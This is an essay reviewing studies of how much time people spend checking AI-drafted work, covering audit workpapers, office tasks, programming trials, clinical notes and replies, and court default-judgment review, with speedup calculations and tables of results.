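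Some professional drafts are so unreliable that the threshold for checking them hardly matters. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests AI agents on audit workpapers, the documents in which auditors record their checks of a company's accounts. A cash workpaper takes an estimated three to five hours by hand. The agents took a median of eight minutes, but on average only 56% of their cash workpapers passed the benchmark's strict standard. For accounts receivable, the money customers owe, the pass rate was 4%. When 96% of drafts fail, a reviewer clearly has to check them, and the remaining question is whether repairing a draft takes longer than starting again.

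### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the prediction about overtrust in an experiment where the reviewer was another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The results are not direct evidence about people, but the design lets the experimenter set the error rate, choose what to tell the reviewer about it, and count exactly how much the reviewer checks.

The task was the brief from the story of the two analysts, with nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports. The companies filed these reports after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewer couldn't have memorised the answers. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some drafts. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Looking up all nine lines therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more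 than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it looked up every line in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. The search theory predicts a smoother increase. A partial check would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

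Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts from a set in which 30% were wrong, but told it that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. Based on the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved, per draft, about 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of damage.

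The extra errors all occurred because the model opened fewer lines. Whenever it opened a line that showed a figure was wrong, it corrected the figure. Telling it to treat the stated 3% error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. If human reviewers behaved similarly, an employer would gain more by making sure they open the sources than by reminding them to be sceptical. But people get tired, have reputations to protect and aren't given a price list for their errors, so whether they behave this way would need a separate experiment.

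The experiment also included a case where review wasted time. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model that wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In one arm, the reviewer checked every line of 20 unaltered drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone and took 3.2 times as long.

### How review limits the speedup

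However good a model becomes, a workflow in which a person reviews every output takes at least as long as the review. The best evidence on how much this matters across professions is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on realistic office work in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and auditors. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and other experts compared the models' documents with human ones without being told which were which. The headline claim at launch was that leading models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) pointed out that this figure counts only the model's running time and fees and leaves out the human work around it.

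Patwardhan and colleagues' own appendix puts some of the human work back. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 published tasks, and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. The appendix imagines an expert who gets a draft, reviews it and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task from scratch:

average time = drafting time + review time + (share of drafts rejected × time to do the task)

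GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, took about 4.5 minutes per draft, and graders preferred its work to the human expert's 39% of the time. If the expert reviews each draft for 109 minutes and redoes the other 61% of tasks at 404 minutes each, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, compared with 90 times when only the model's time counts. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speedup is 1.39 times. Graders preferred drafts from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, only 12.5% of the time, so reviewing one and usually redoing the task was slower than working alone, at 0.87 times the speed of an unaided expert. Asking GPT-4o for repeated drafts reduced the speed to 0.46 times.

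The weakest assumption is that every rejected draft needs a complete redo, because a draft can lose to an expert's version and still be usable. When other experts graded the severity of GPT-5's losing attempts, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If the reviewer redid only that 29% and accepted the rest, the work would go a little over two times faster. Lijo calculates a range of speedups instead of assuming a single repair time. The speedup is 1.12 times with a complete redo and 404 ÷ 113.5, or 3.56 times, with repairs that take no time. Even a perfect model that wrote instantly would give a speedup of only about 3.7 times in this workflow, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review.

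The ceiling depends on the 109 minutes that graders took the first time they assessed a given task. They had to rank two or more documents and had not done the work themselves, so a professional who already knew the case might need much less time. At 30 minutes per review, the ceiling would be nearly 12 times. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error, and it leaves out the disproportionate harm of a catastrophic mistake. However, it ignores the time a supervisor would spend reviewing the human expert's version, which would raise the ceiling.

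### Figures for 2026 models

Models have since become much better at these tasks. The *GDPval* poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reported that the best one matched or beat human experts in roughly 74% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for that model, which OpenAI has since superseded. The speed table in the conference version of *GDPval* stops at GPT-5, but putting 84.9% into the same formula, with drafting and review times unchanged, gives a speedup of about 2.3 times. Review then takes up well over half of the remaining time, so faster checking would help more than further improvement in the drafts.

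Experts who work with AI seem to save less time than the formula implies. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used records of experts doing the same 220 tasks with and without AI. The experts used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 through an ordinary chat window. Including prompting, waiting, review and correction, the tasks took about 23% less time on average with AI, a speedup of 1.3 times. The formula predicts a speedup of about two times for Opus 4.7, which wins or ties on about 80% of the tasks.

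The gap has several possible explanations. Different people worked in the two conditions, so some of the difference could come from who they were. The averages also weight occupations by economic importance, which OpenAI's did not. Experts probably also do more than accept or discard a draft. They may steer the model, edit its work and use some of the time they save to improve the document. Indirect evidence supports this last explanation. Zeinali and colleagues found that the work of a third model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat the AI-assisted expert documents only about half as often as the unassisted ones. The judge was a language model, which agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons about whether GLM 5.2 had at least tied.

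If the assisted documents really were better, AI saved time and improved quality, and there is no need to calculate a break-even cost. But judges could prefer a polished report that contains a wrong figure, and the study didn't audit the documents for errors that would matter to a client.

### One trial, several headlines

Even a randomised experiment with good records can support several different claims about time. The best-known example is a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The headline result was that AI made them 19% slower.

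Lijo reanalysed METR's published data and got four different numbers, depending on how he averaged the times and whether he adjusted for task length.

| | Adjusted for expected task length | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time on a typical task | +19% | +23% |
| Change in total hours | +24% | +34% |

The adjustment matters because the tasks done with AI happened to be longer. Before the random assignment, developers had expected them to take 116 minutes on average, against 106 for the others. Choosing between the rows is harder, and in some datasets one can show a slowdown while the other shows a speedup. If AI made a ten-minute task take 15 minutes and cut a 200-minute task to 160, the average proportional change would be a 15% increase, but the total would fall from 210 minutes to 175. Lijo prefers total hours because that is what a manager would ask about. For METR's data, both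 rows show that AI slowed the work down.

METR's trial was small, and its range of uncertainty ran from 2% to 39% slower with AI. A method that Lijo considers safer with so few developers gives a range that just includes zero. To detect a 10% change reliably, a similar trial would need about 1,350 tasks instead of 246. Nobody can tell from the data how often AI helped, because developers did each task only once, either with AI or without, and we don't know how long it would have taken the other way. The results are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

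The one rough indication of escaped errors in the data is the time developers spent on fixes after someone else had reviewed their code. It averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

METR's follow-up with late-2025 tools suggested the opposite. Among nine developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI by one average and 25% less by another. METR warned that the people and tasks in the sample may not have been typical, and it announced a new design. Much better models have since replaced the tools in both trials, so neither result describes programming today. A percentage change in time means little unless the study also states which average it used and how good the finished work was.

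### What workers say about checking

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and in 2026 they contributed to a series of headlines about time lost to checking. Gaetano (2026), in *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, told accountants that verification was reducing the time they saved. Cawley (2026) made a stronger claim in the title *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*.

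Both headlines are consistent with the view that AI saves time, because checking cancels only part of the saving. Someone who spends most of the day correcting drafts may still finish sooner than when they wrote everything themselves. Correcting other people's documents has also always been a large part of the job for auditors and senior lawyers.

To know whether AI saved time, a worker has to estimate how long the task would have taken without it, and people are bad at this. The developers in METR's study overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, and the Stanford physicians also thought AI helped them more than it did. Self-reported savings are therefore weak evidence of real ones, though these results don't prove that people underestimate checking time in particular.

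Self-reports are even less useful for measuring escaped errors, because workers can't report errors they didn't notice. In Lijo's story, the second analyst would report that AI saved 84 minutes and that checking took almost no time, while the first would report a smaller saving and complain about the checking. A company that acted on these answers might try to make the first analyst work more like the second.

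Software companies can avoid some of these problems because their tools record when each review starts and ends. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the analytics firm Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time and bugs per developer had both grown several times faster than those gains. These data have no comparison group, so other changes at the companies could account for part of the growth. They do include reviewers' time, which a survey asking the code's authors how much time they saved would miss.

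## Time spent reviewing drafts in medicine

Electronic health records log how long clinicians spend on a document, so studies of medical drafts don't have to rely on clinicians' own estimates. However, the logs usually give only one total per document, which combines checking, correcting and any writing from scratch. Most of these studies can therefore show whether a draft saved time, but not how much of the remaining time clinicians spent checking it.

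### Visit notes

An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts a note of the visit, which the clinician then reviews and edits. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to use one of two commercial scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to write notes as usual. The two-month trial began in November 2024.

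Physicians with the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group, which had no scribe, also became 18 seconds faster, so Nabla can account for only about 23 seconds of the reduction. Relative to the control group, the reduction was 9.5%, with a range of uncertainty from 1.8% to 17.2%. Physicians with DAX, another AI scribe, showed no significant change.

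A study without a control group would have estimated Nabla's effect at nearly twice its real size. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a much larger group in which the same error could have occurred. The 3,442 physicians with a scribe went from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per note, while colleagues without one went from 5.0 to 4.7.

Physicians in the UCLA trial used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so the averages include many notes it didn't draft. If their other notes took as long as they would have without the trial, Nabla saved roughly 80 seconds on each note it drafted. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a similar saving of 73 seconds per encounter, a 28% reduction. But the emergency physicians chose when to use the scribe and may have picked the encounters where it helped most.

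Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises a 24-week University of Wisconsin trial of an ambient AI scribe with 66 practitioners. In this "stepped-wedge" trial, everyone eventually got the scribe but started at randomly assigned times, so researchers could compare early starters with people still waiting. With the scribe, practitioners spent about 22 minutes less per day on notes. They also seemed to work half an hour less outside their scheduled hours, but that result lost its statistical significance when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of daily observations. Ratings of the notes' quality remained high, with averages from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5 depending on the criterion. The software company did not fund the trial, according to Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial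 Intelligence* (2026).

Time savings in routine use are a little smaller. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. Its "difference-in-differences" method subtracts the change among clinicians without the scribe from the change among those with it. The scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a fall of about 10%. Clinicians who used it in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes, but only 32% of adopters used it that much. At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, so the two groups may have differed in ways the method could not account for.

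Total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, less than the 16 minutes saved on documentation, and after-hours work did not change significantly. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other tasks, such as answering messages or reviewing documentation for accuracy. They did not measure this, and the difference between the two estimates is small enough that it could be due to chance. If clinicians do spend some of the saved time reviewing the scribe's notes, a study that measured only writing time would overstate the time saved.

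In a primary care simulation, the time saved by an AI scribe depended on what was measured. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69%. But whole visits, including the time to review and edit the note, were not significantly shorter.

### Discharge documents

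A discharge summary draws on a much longer record than a visit note, whose contents the clinician has just heard. A draft of the summary could therefore save more writing, but it also needs more checking.

In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (2026), Takayama, Sado and colleagues in Kyoto gave 17 ophthalmology physicians the records of six simulated patients. For each patient, the physicians had to write a discharge summary and then a referral to another doctor. Eight physicians edited drafts from a model that extracted facts from the record and put them into a template. The other nine filled in the same template by hand. The researchers timed both groups and had specialists grade the results.

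Without drafts, physicians took about seven and a half minutes to write a summary and under three to write a referral. With drafts, they were 59 seconds faster on summaries and 53 seconds slower on referrals, but neither difference was statistically significant. For summaries, the results were compatible with anything from a saving of two and a half minutes to a loss of half a minute. Both differences were significant in a secondary analysis, but it did not account for likely similarities between documents by the same person, and the 102 summaries came from only 17 people.

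Takayama and colleagues suggest that referrals vary more in their wording, so physicians had to rework the rigid template to suit their own style. Task order is another possible explanation, because everyone wrote the referral second, after reading the patient's record and writing a summary. By then, physicians without a draft could write from memory, while those with one had another unfamiliar text to check.

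The clearer benefit was in quality. The specialists didn't know how each document had come about, and gave these average scores out of 10:

| | Edited draft | Written by hand | Unedited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The advantage of edited drafts over handwritten documents was statistically significant for referrals but not for summaries. So the drafts may have added almost a minute per referral but improved the referrals, which could be worthwhile. But only one specialist graded each case, and all the graders had co-written the study. More than half the time, they also correctly guessed how physicians had produced a document, so they were not completely blind.

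Physicians in Seoul saved a much larger share of their time. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first manually and then by editing a language model's drafts. The median time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. The model was a small one based on Llama 3, which the researchers had trained further on medical text and 592 of the hospital's cases.

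The design probably exaggerates the saving. All six physicians wrote by hand first, then saw the same 50 cases with drafts after a one-hour break, in a different order. By then they already knew each case and had practised with the system on 50 notes. A fairer design would have given half the physicians the drafts first. The times also don't reflect errors that the physicians missed, and one physician left an invented procedure in a note.

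Three other emergency physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing their origin. Edited drafts scored higher than manually written notes on completeness, correctness, conciseness and clinical usefulness. But the unedited drafts scored slightly higher than the edited ones on completeness (4.34 against 4.23) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38). The raters saw each draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and when Song and colleagues counted only the first viewing, the unedited drafts no longer had a significant advantage. In Seoul, editing mainly made the notes shorter, whereas in Kyoto it turned the worst documents into the best.

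The time saved was also small in Stanford's pilot, where physicians wrote discharge summaries for real patients. Those summaries take much longer to write by hand than the Kyoto and Seoul documents did, perhaps partly because the Kyoto and Seoul writers had tidy test cases and no interruptions.

### Replies to patients

Replies to patients' written questions are the only documents here for which a study timed reading and writing separately. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital between March and June 2024. A GPT-4 model drafted an answer to each question, and the clinician chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page.

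| Median time, in seconds | Blank page | Draft, mostly kept or partly reused | Draft, almost all discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting the reply | 34 | 53 | 54 |
| Writing or editing | 88 | 74 | 100 |
| Total | 157 | 153 | 171 |

When clinicians reused at least a tenth of the draft, they spent 14 seconds less on writing but 19 seconds more on reading. The total was practically the same as with a blank page. (Medians of the parts don't add up to the median of the whole.)

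Clinicians opened the draft in 58% of cases but then discarded almost all of it more than half the time. On these figures, opening a draft lost time on average, because a useful draft saved about 4 seconds and one that was not useful added about 14. The comparison isn't a fair test because clinicians may have started from a blank page when the answer was easy. To comply with European rules on medical devices, the hospital had also instructed the model not to give medical advice, which many patients' questions probably required.

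Replies based on a draft were also longer, with a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for replies written from scratch. The extra words might make a reply more helpful or kinder, or they might be padding. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues did not ask patients which replies they preferred.

An earlier pilot at Stanford, in the summer of 2023, also found no time savings. Over five weeks, 162 clinicians used drafts for an average of 20% of their replies, and neither reading nor writing time changed significantly. Far better models have since replaced the ones used at both hospitals.

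A more recent announcement from Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, made the stronger claim that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than they would need to write the reply. According to the announcement, the researchers analysed 146,000 conversations. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), did not time anyone, and no clinician edited a draft for it. It used 144,000 of the conversations as training data and tested models on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

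For each test message, the researchers had a reply that a clinician had written without seeing the model's draft. A second language model compared the two and estimated how much of the draft the clinician would have to delete and how much they would have to add. Drafts from the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance, contained 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. The researchers combined the two figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

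The paper estimates that the best drafts would save some editing, but the idea that editing may take longer than writing is an inference. Drafts could still take more time overall, because the score leaves out the time spent reading them. But the score probably exaggerates the editing. It counts all the changes needed to make a draft match the reply a clinician had in mind, whereas many clinicians would accept a sensible answer in different words. It also gives deletions and additions equal weight, although deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one.

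When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 0.24. By this measure, the best model's drafts were about as useful as a colleague's. A low score doesn't mean that a draft is bad, since there are many good ways to answer the same message.

Some of the mismatches look like faults in the drafts. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special guidance or training did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman on an acid-reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Correcting a draft like that takes little typing, but the physician has to think of the question.

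Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft would help clinicians substantially only if they had to edit less than 30% of it. The Dartmouth team plans to measure actual editing time.

### Chronic-disease reports

Physicians in one small study edited drafts very little but reported no saving in work, although Burdick's threshold assumes that less editing means less work. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a tool that drafts reports on how well patients with conditions such as diabetes are keeping to their treatment. It combines medication lists, readings from home devices and conversations with the patient, and shows charts of the data next to the sentences they support. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports,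 changed an estimated 8.3% of the text and found no safety-critical problems.

Writing such a report by hand typically takes 15 minutes or more. The three physicians rated the time and effort saved on a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant the same as writing by hand. Their ratings were 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38, an average of 4.79, so they disagreed on whether the tool helped. Nobody timed the work. Physicians elsewhere have overestimated their savings, so it is notable that these three reported none on average, but three people's impressions are weak evidence of the actual time saved.

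Zhang and colleagues call the result an "accountability paradox". The physicians remained responsible for the whole report, so they felt they had to verify all of it however accurate the drafts were. Yuvaraj makes a similar argument about lawyers. The study didn't measure how much the physicians checked, so the explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, better drafts will reduce the time spent fixing errors but not do much to reduce the time spent checking for them.

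The researchers want tools that let physicians check selectively, as well as changes to liability and insurance. Lijo's calculation also favours less checking when errors are rare, but 24 reports are far too few to show that they are. In the Dutch comparison, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, reviewers fully trusted 85% of the model's unedited summaries, partly trusted 12% and rejected 3%. A physician who doesn't know in advance which drafts reviewers would reject has good reason to read them all.

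### When a draft saves time

A draft replaces the work of writing, but the clinician still has to know the case and now also has to read the draft. Whether it saves time overall depends on the length of the document, how well the clinician knows the case, and the quality of the draft.

| Document | Time by hand | Change with a draft | Reviewer's knowledge of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note (Lukac and colleagues, Nabla) | 4½ minutes | 23 seconds less | Had just seen the patient |
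| Discharge summary (Takayama and colleagues) | About 7½ minutes | 59 seconds less, not significant | None beforehand |
| Referral (Takayama and colleagues) | Under 3 minutes | 53 seconds more, not significant | Had just finished the summary |
| Emergency discharge note (Song and colleagues) | 70 seconds | About 35 seconds less | Had written up the case that day |
| Reply to a patient (Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues) | 157 seconds | 4 seconds less, not significant | Varied |

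Drafts save little time when the document is very short. In the Dutch hospital, the median reply written without a draft was 34 words, which a busy clinician can type almost as fast as they can read and adjust a 50-word draft. In Seoul, drafts saved about 24 seconds when the emergency physician had handled the case alone and 49 seconds when several specialists had been involved, presumably because there was more to write.

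Drafts of longer documents don't always save more time, however. Burdick's colleagues report savings on short messages, because longer drafts can contain incorrect information. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology*, documentation time fell mainly for shorter visits, in a specialty with very complex patients. A long document about a simple case may be the best candidate for a draft, since it takes a lot of typing and has few facts to check. When a document is long because the case is complicated, there is more to check as well as more to write.

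Clinicians can check a draft faster when they know the case. This helps to explain why scribes save time on visit notes, since the clinician was in the room and can compare most of the draft with memory. Knowing the case also makes writing faster, so a draft saves less time. A physician who has just summarised a patient's stay, for example, can write the referral in under three minutes. Drafts should help most when the clinician knows what the document should contain but still has a lot to type. A clinician who doesn't know the case may also find a draft useful as a guide to the record, as Liang did at Stanford, but checking it properly still requires reading the record.

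Clinicians lose time on poor drafts because they read them and then write the reply anyway. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who discarded almost all of a draft took longest. Today's models are much stronger than those in any of these studies, so clinicians should discard fewer drafts and fix drafts faster. However, the experience of the physicians in Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that checking may take just as long.

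### Feeling less burdened

Clinicians often report that drafts make their work easier even when their logged time falls little or not at all. At UCLA, physicians with DAX saved no significant time, but their task-load score fell by 40 points more than the control group's on a 400-point scale. With Nabla, which did save time, the score fell by 32 points more than the control group's. Work exhaustion also improved slightly more with DAX. The differences between the two products are too small to rank them, but time saved can't be the only reason physicians felt better.

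In the 2023 Stanford pilot of drafted replies to patients, clinicians who answered surveys before and after also reported lower task load and less exhaustion, although the time they spent on replies had not changed. In Wisconsin, work exhaustion fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. *Large Language Models in Surgery* cites a multicentre study in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days of starting to use a scribe.

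Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-site comparison, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings were unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout found in earlier studies. Another plausible explanation is that scribes change the visit itself. Physicians at UCLA said they could engage better with patients, and those in paediatric oncology took fewer notes while families were talking. The Stanford researchers' explanation, that revising feels easier than writing, may also apply.

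Some of the reported relief may come from enthusiasm for a new tool. Clinicians know whether they have a scribe, so randomisation can't remove the effect of their expectations on survey answers. The UCLA trial lasted only two months, and Lukac and colleagues say that larger trials need to confirm its results on burnout. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, however, physicians reported less work from writing notes, but their symptoms of burnout did not change significantly.

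That study also illustrates why a hospital shouldn't estimate time saved from clinicians' impressions. Most clinicians reported saving hours per week outside the clinic. The logs covered only the heaviest users, who probably saved the most time, and even they spent only 13.6 minutes less per day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week.

A hospital that relied on its clinicians' estimates of time saved might schedule extra patients to fill hours that clinicians hadn't actually saved. In the five-site comparison, clinicians with a scribe saw about half a patient more per week, and none of the health systems required them to book extra patients in order to get one. If a hospital did require this, the added work could easily use up the few minutes the scribe saves, and perhaps undo the relief clinicians feel as well.

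## Review with cited evidence in courts and research reviews

Court staff and researchers often check individual facts against documents, such as whether a debt collector sued in time or how many patients a trial enrolled. Each answer is right or wrong, so an experiment can measure how long people take and how many errors they miss. Errors are harder to measure in a discharge summary, which doctors can write well in many ways.

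### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask the court for a default judgment, which grants the claim without a contest. Many of these requests come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in Los Angeles, so in most cases only the court will notice a mistake in the paperwork.

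Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, describe a court that receives as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case file, which averages about 55 pages, and check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first.

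With the court's judges and attorneys, the researchers built a "Default Assistant" that answers a series of legal questions about each case. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Software has already converted the filings to text and stored them page by page. A search retrieves the 4 or 10 most relevant pages.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts the quotes and tables needed to answer the question.
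3. A program looks for each extract in the original filing. It replaces the model's version with the exact text and discards anything it can't find.
4. The model receives only the remaining extracts. It recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes a short explanation that cites them.

The reviewer then sees, for example, a statement that the complaint gives a date for the last payment, the sentence that gives it, and a link to the highlighted page. The program in step 3 keeps out invented quotations. It can't detect that the model chose the wrong quotation, or that a page the search didn't retrieve contradicts the quotation. A reviewer may notice a badly chosen quotation by reading it, but would have to go through the filing to find the contradicting page.

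### The trial with law students

Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training that a court attorney helped design. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. The researchers compared 204 case reviews from each group with the majority verdict of three trained annotators.

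Students with the assistant were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for the others. The paper reports this as a 6.0% improvement, which means the share of wrong decisions fell by almost half. Those with the assistant were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half per case. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, used 217 reviews per group and reported a 5.6% improvement in accuracy.

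| Requirement | Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and lawsuit filed in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% (not significant) |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% (not significant) |
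| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements. A reviewer checking these normally has to search many pages for a particular date, amount or address, and a citation removes most of that search. The assistant saved less time on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, and on the debtor's agreement, for which the reviewer already knows where to look. This supports the view that checking an answer is easier than producing one, at least when finding the evidence is most of the work.

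Some of the remaining errors may be differences of opinion. Annotators agreed on the last payment date in 88% of cases, and the assisted students matched the majority verdict equally often.

### False alarms and missed defects

Students could err by rejecting a sound claim or accepting a defective one, and most of the improvement came from fewer wrongful rejections. The paper's figures imply that unassisted students wrongly rejected a requirement about 145 times, and assisted students about 75 times.

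Assisted students also found more real defects, but the difference was much smaller. Of the 89 unmet requirements that each group reviewed, unassisted students noticed 67 and assisted students noticed 75. Six of the eight extra defects concerned one requirement, that the plaintiff must not ask for more than the original complaint did. Assisted students found one fewer defect concerning the debtor's address. Of the 11 cases with a defect serious enough to prevent a judgment, unassisted students rejected 8 and assisted students rejected 9.

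These numbers are too small to show reliably how the assistant affects missed defects. In the earlier version of the paper, assisted students found slightly fewer errors in the written-off balance than unassisted students (13 against 14, out of 17). In the later version, which used a slightly different set of reviews, they found slightly more (12 against 11, out of 14). The time limit may also have favoured the assistant, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a defect that a slow student never reached could count as missed.

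A wrongful rejection delays the debt buyer and makes more work for the court, while a missed defect can cost a debtor part of their wages. The trial shows fairly clearly that the assistant reduced wrongful rejections, but the evidence about missed defects is weak.

### Students compared with the assistant alone

The assistant's recommendations were right about 93% of the time. Students who used it were about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, and about five points more accurate than students without it. Students using the assistant did better than it did alone on six of the seven requirements, but these differences could be due to chance. They were less accurate on the other requirement, whether the request matched the complaint (91% against the assistant's 93%).

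Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but sometimes relied on it too much, accepting a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students had judged correctly. This happened across requirements, but in only a few cases for each.

The assisted students beat the assistant by only about one percentage point, probably because they overruled some of its correct recommendations as well as its mistakes. Across all seven requirements, the assistant made about 104 errors in 1,428 decisions, and the assisted students made about 90. If the students corrected more than half of the assistant's errors, they must also have rejected roughly 40 or more correct recommendations. Reviewers who were better at telling which recommendations to overrule could have gained much more from the same assistant.

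Experienced court attorneys might be better at the task than students who were new to it. They also have only four minutes per case, and they don't normally work from an explicit checklist like the one both groups of students had. With so little time, an unassisted attorney may miss more than the students did, so the assistant could help more. But an attorney who uses it for months may begin to accept its recommendations without reading the citations, and a four-hour session is too short to show this. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court.

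### Unemployment claims in Colorado

In Colorado, people who used an AI tool produced work no better than that of colleagues without it, even though the tool looked good compared with past practice. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report this in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, a study done with the state agency that decides unemployment claims. Adjudicators there have to establish why a person left their job, and they send the worker and the employer follow-up questions when the two accounts conflict or are incomplete. Many adjudicators keep their own collections of questions to copy and adapt.

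The researchers built a tool with two models. The first suggests topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses topics and can add instructions. The second model then drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit. Claimants' data could not leave the agency's own computing environment, so the researchers used small versions of the open model Llama 3, which they trained further on questions written by experienced adjudicators.

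Eight adjudicators worked on past claims, alternating between weeks with and without the tool, and produced 788 drafts. Quality assurance staff at the agency then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

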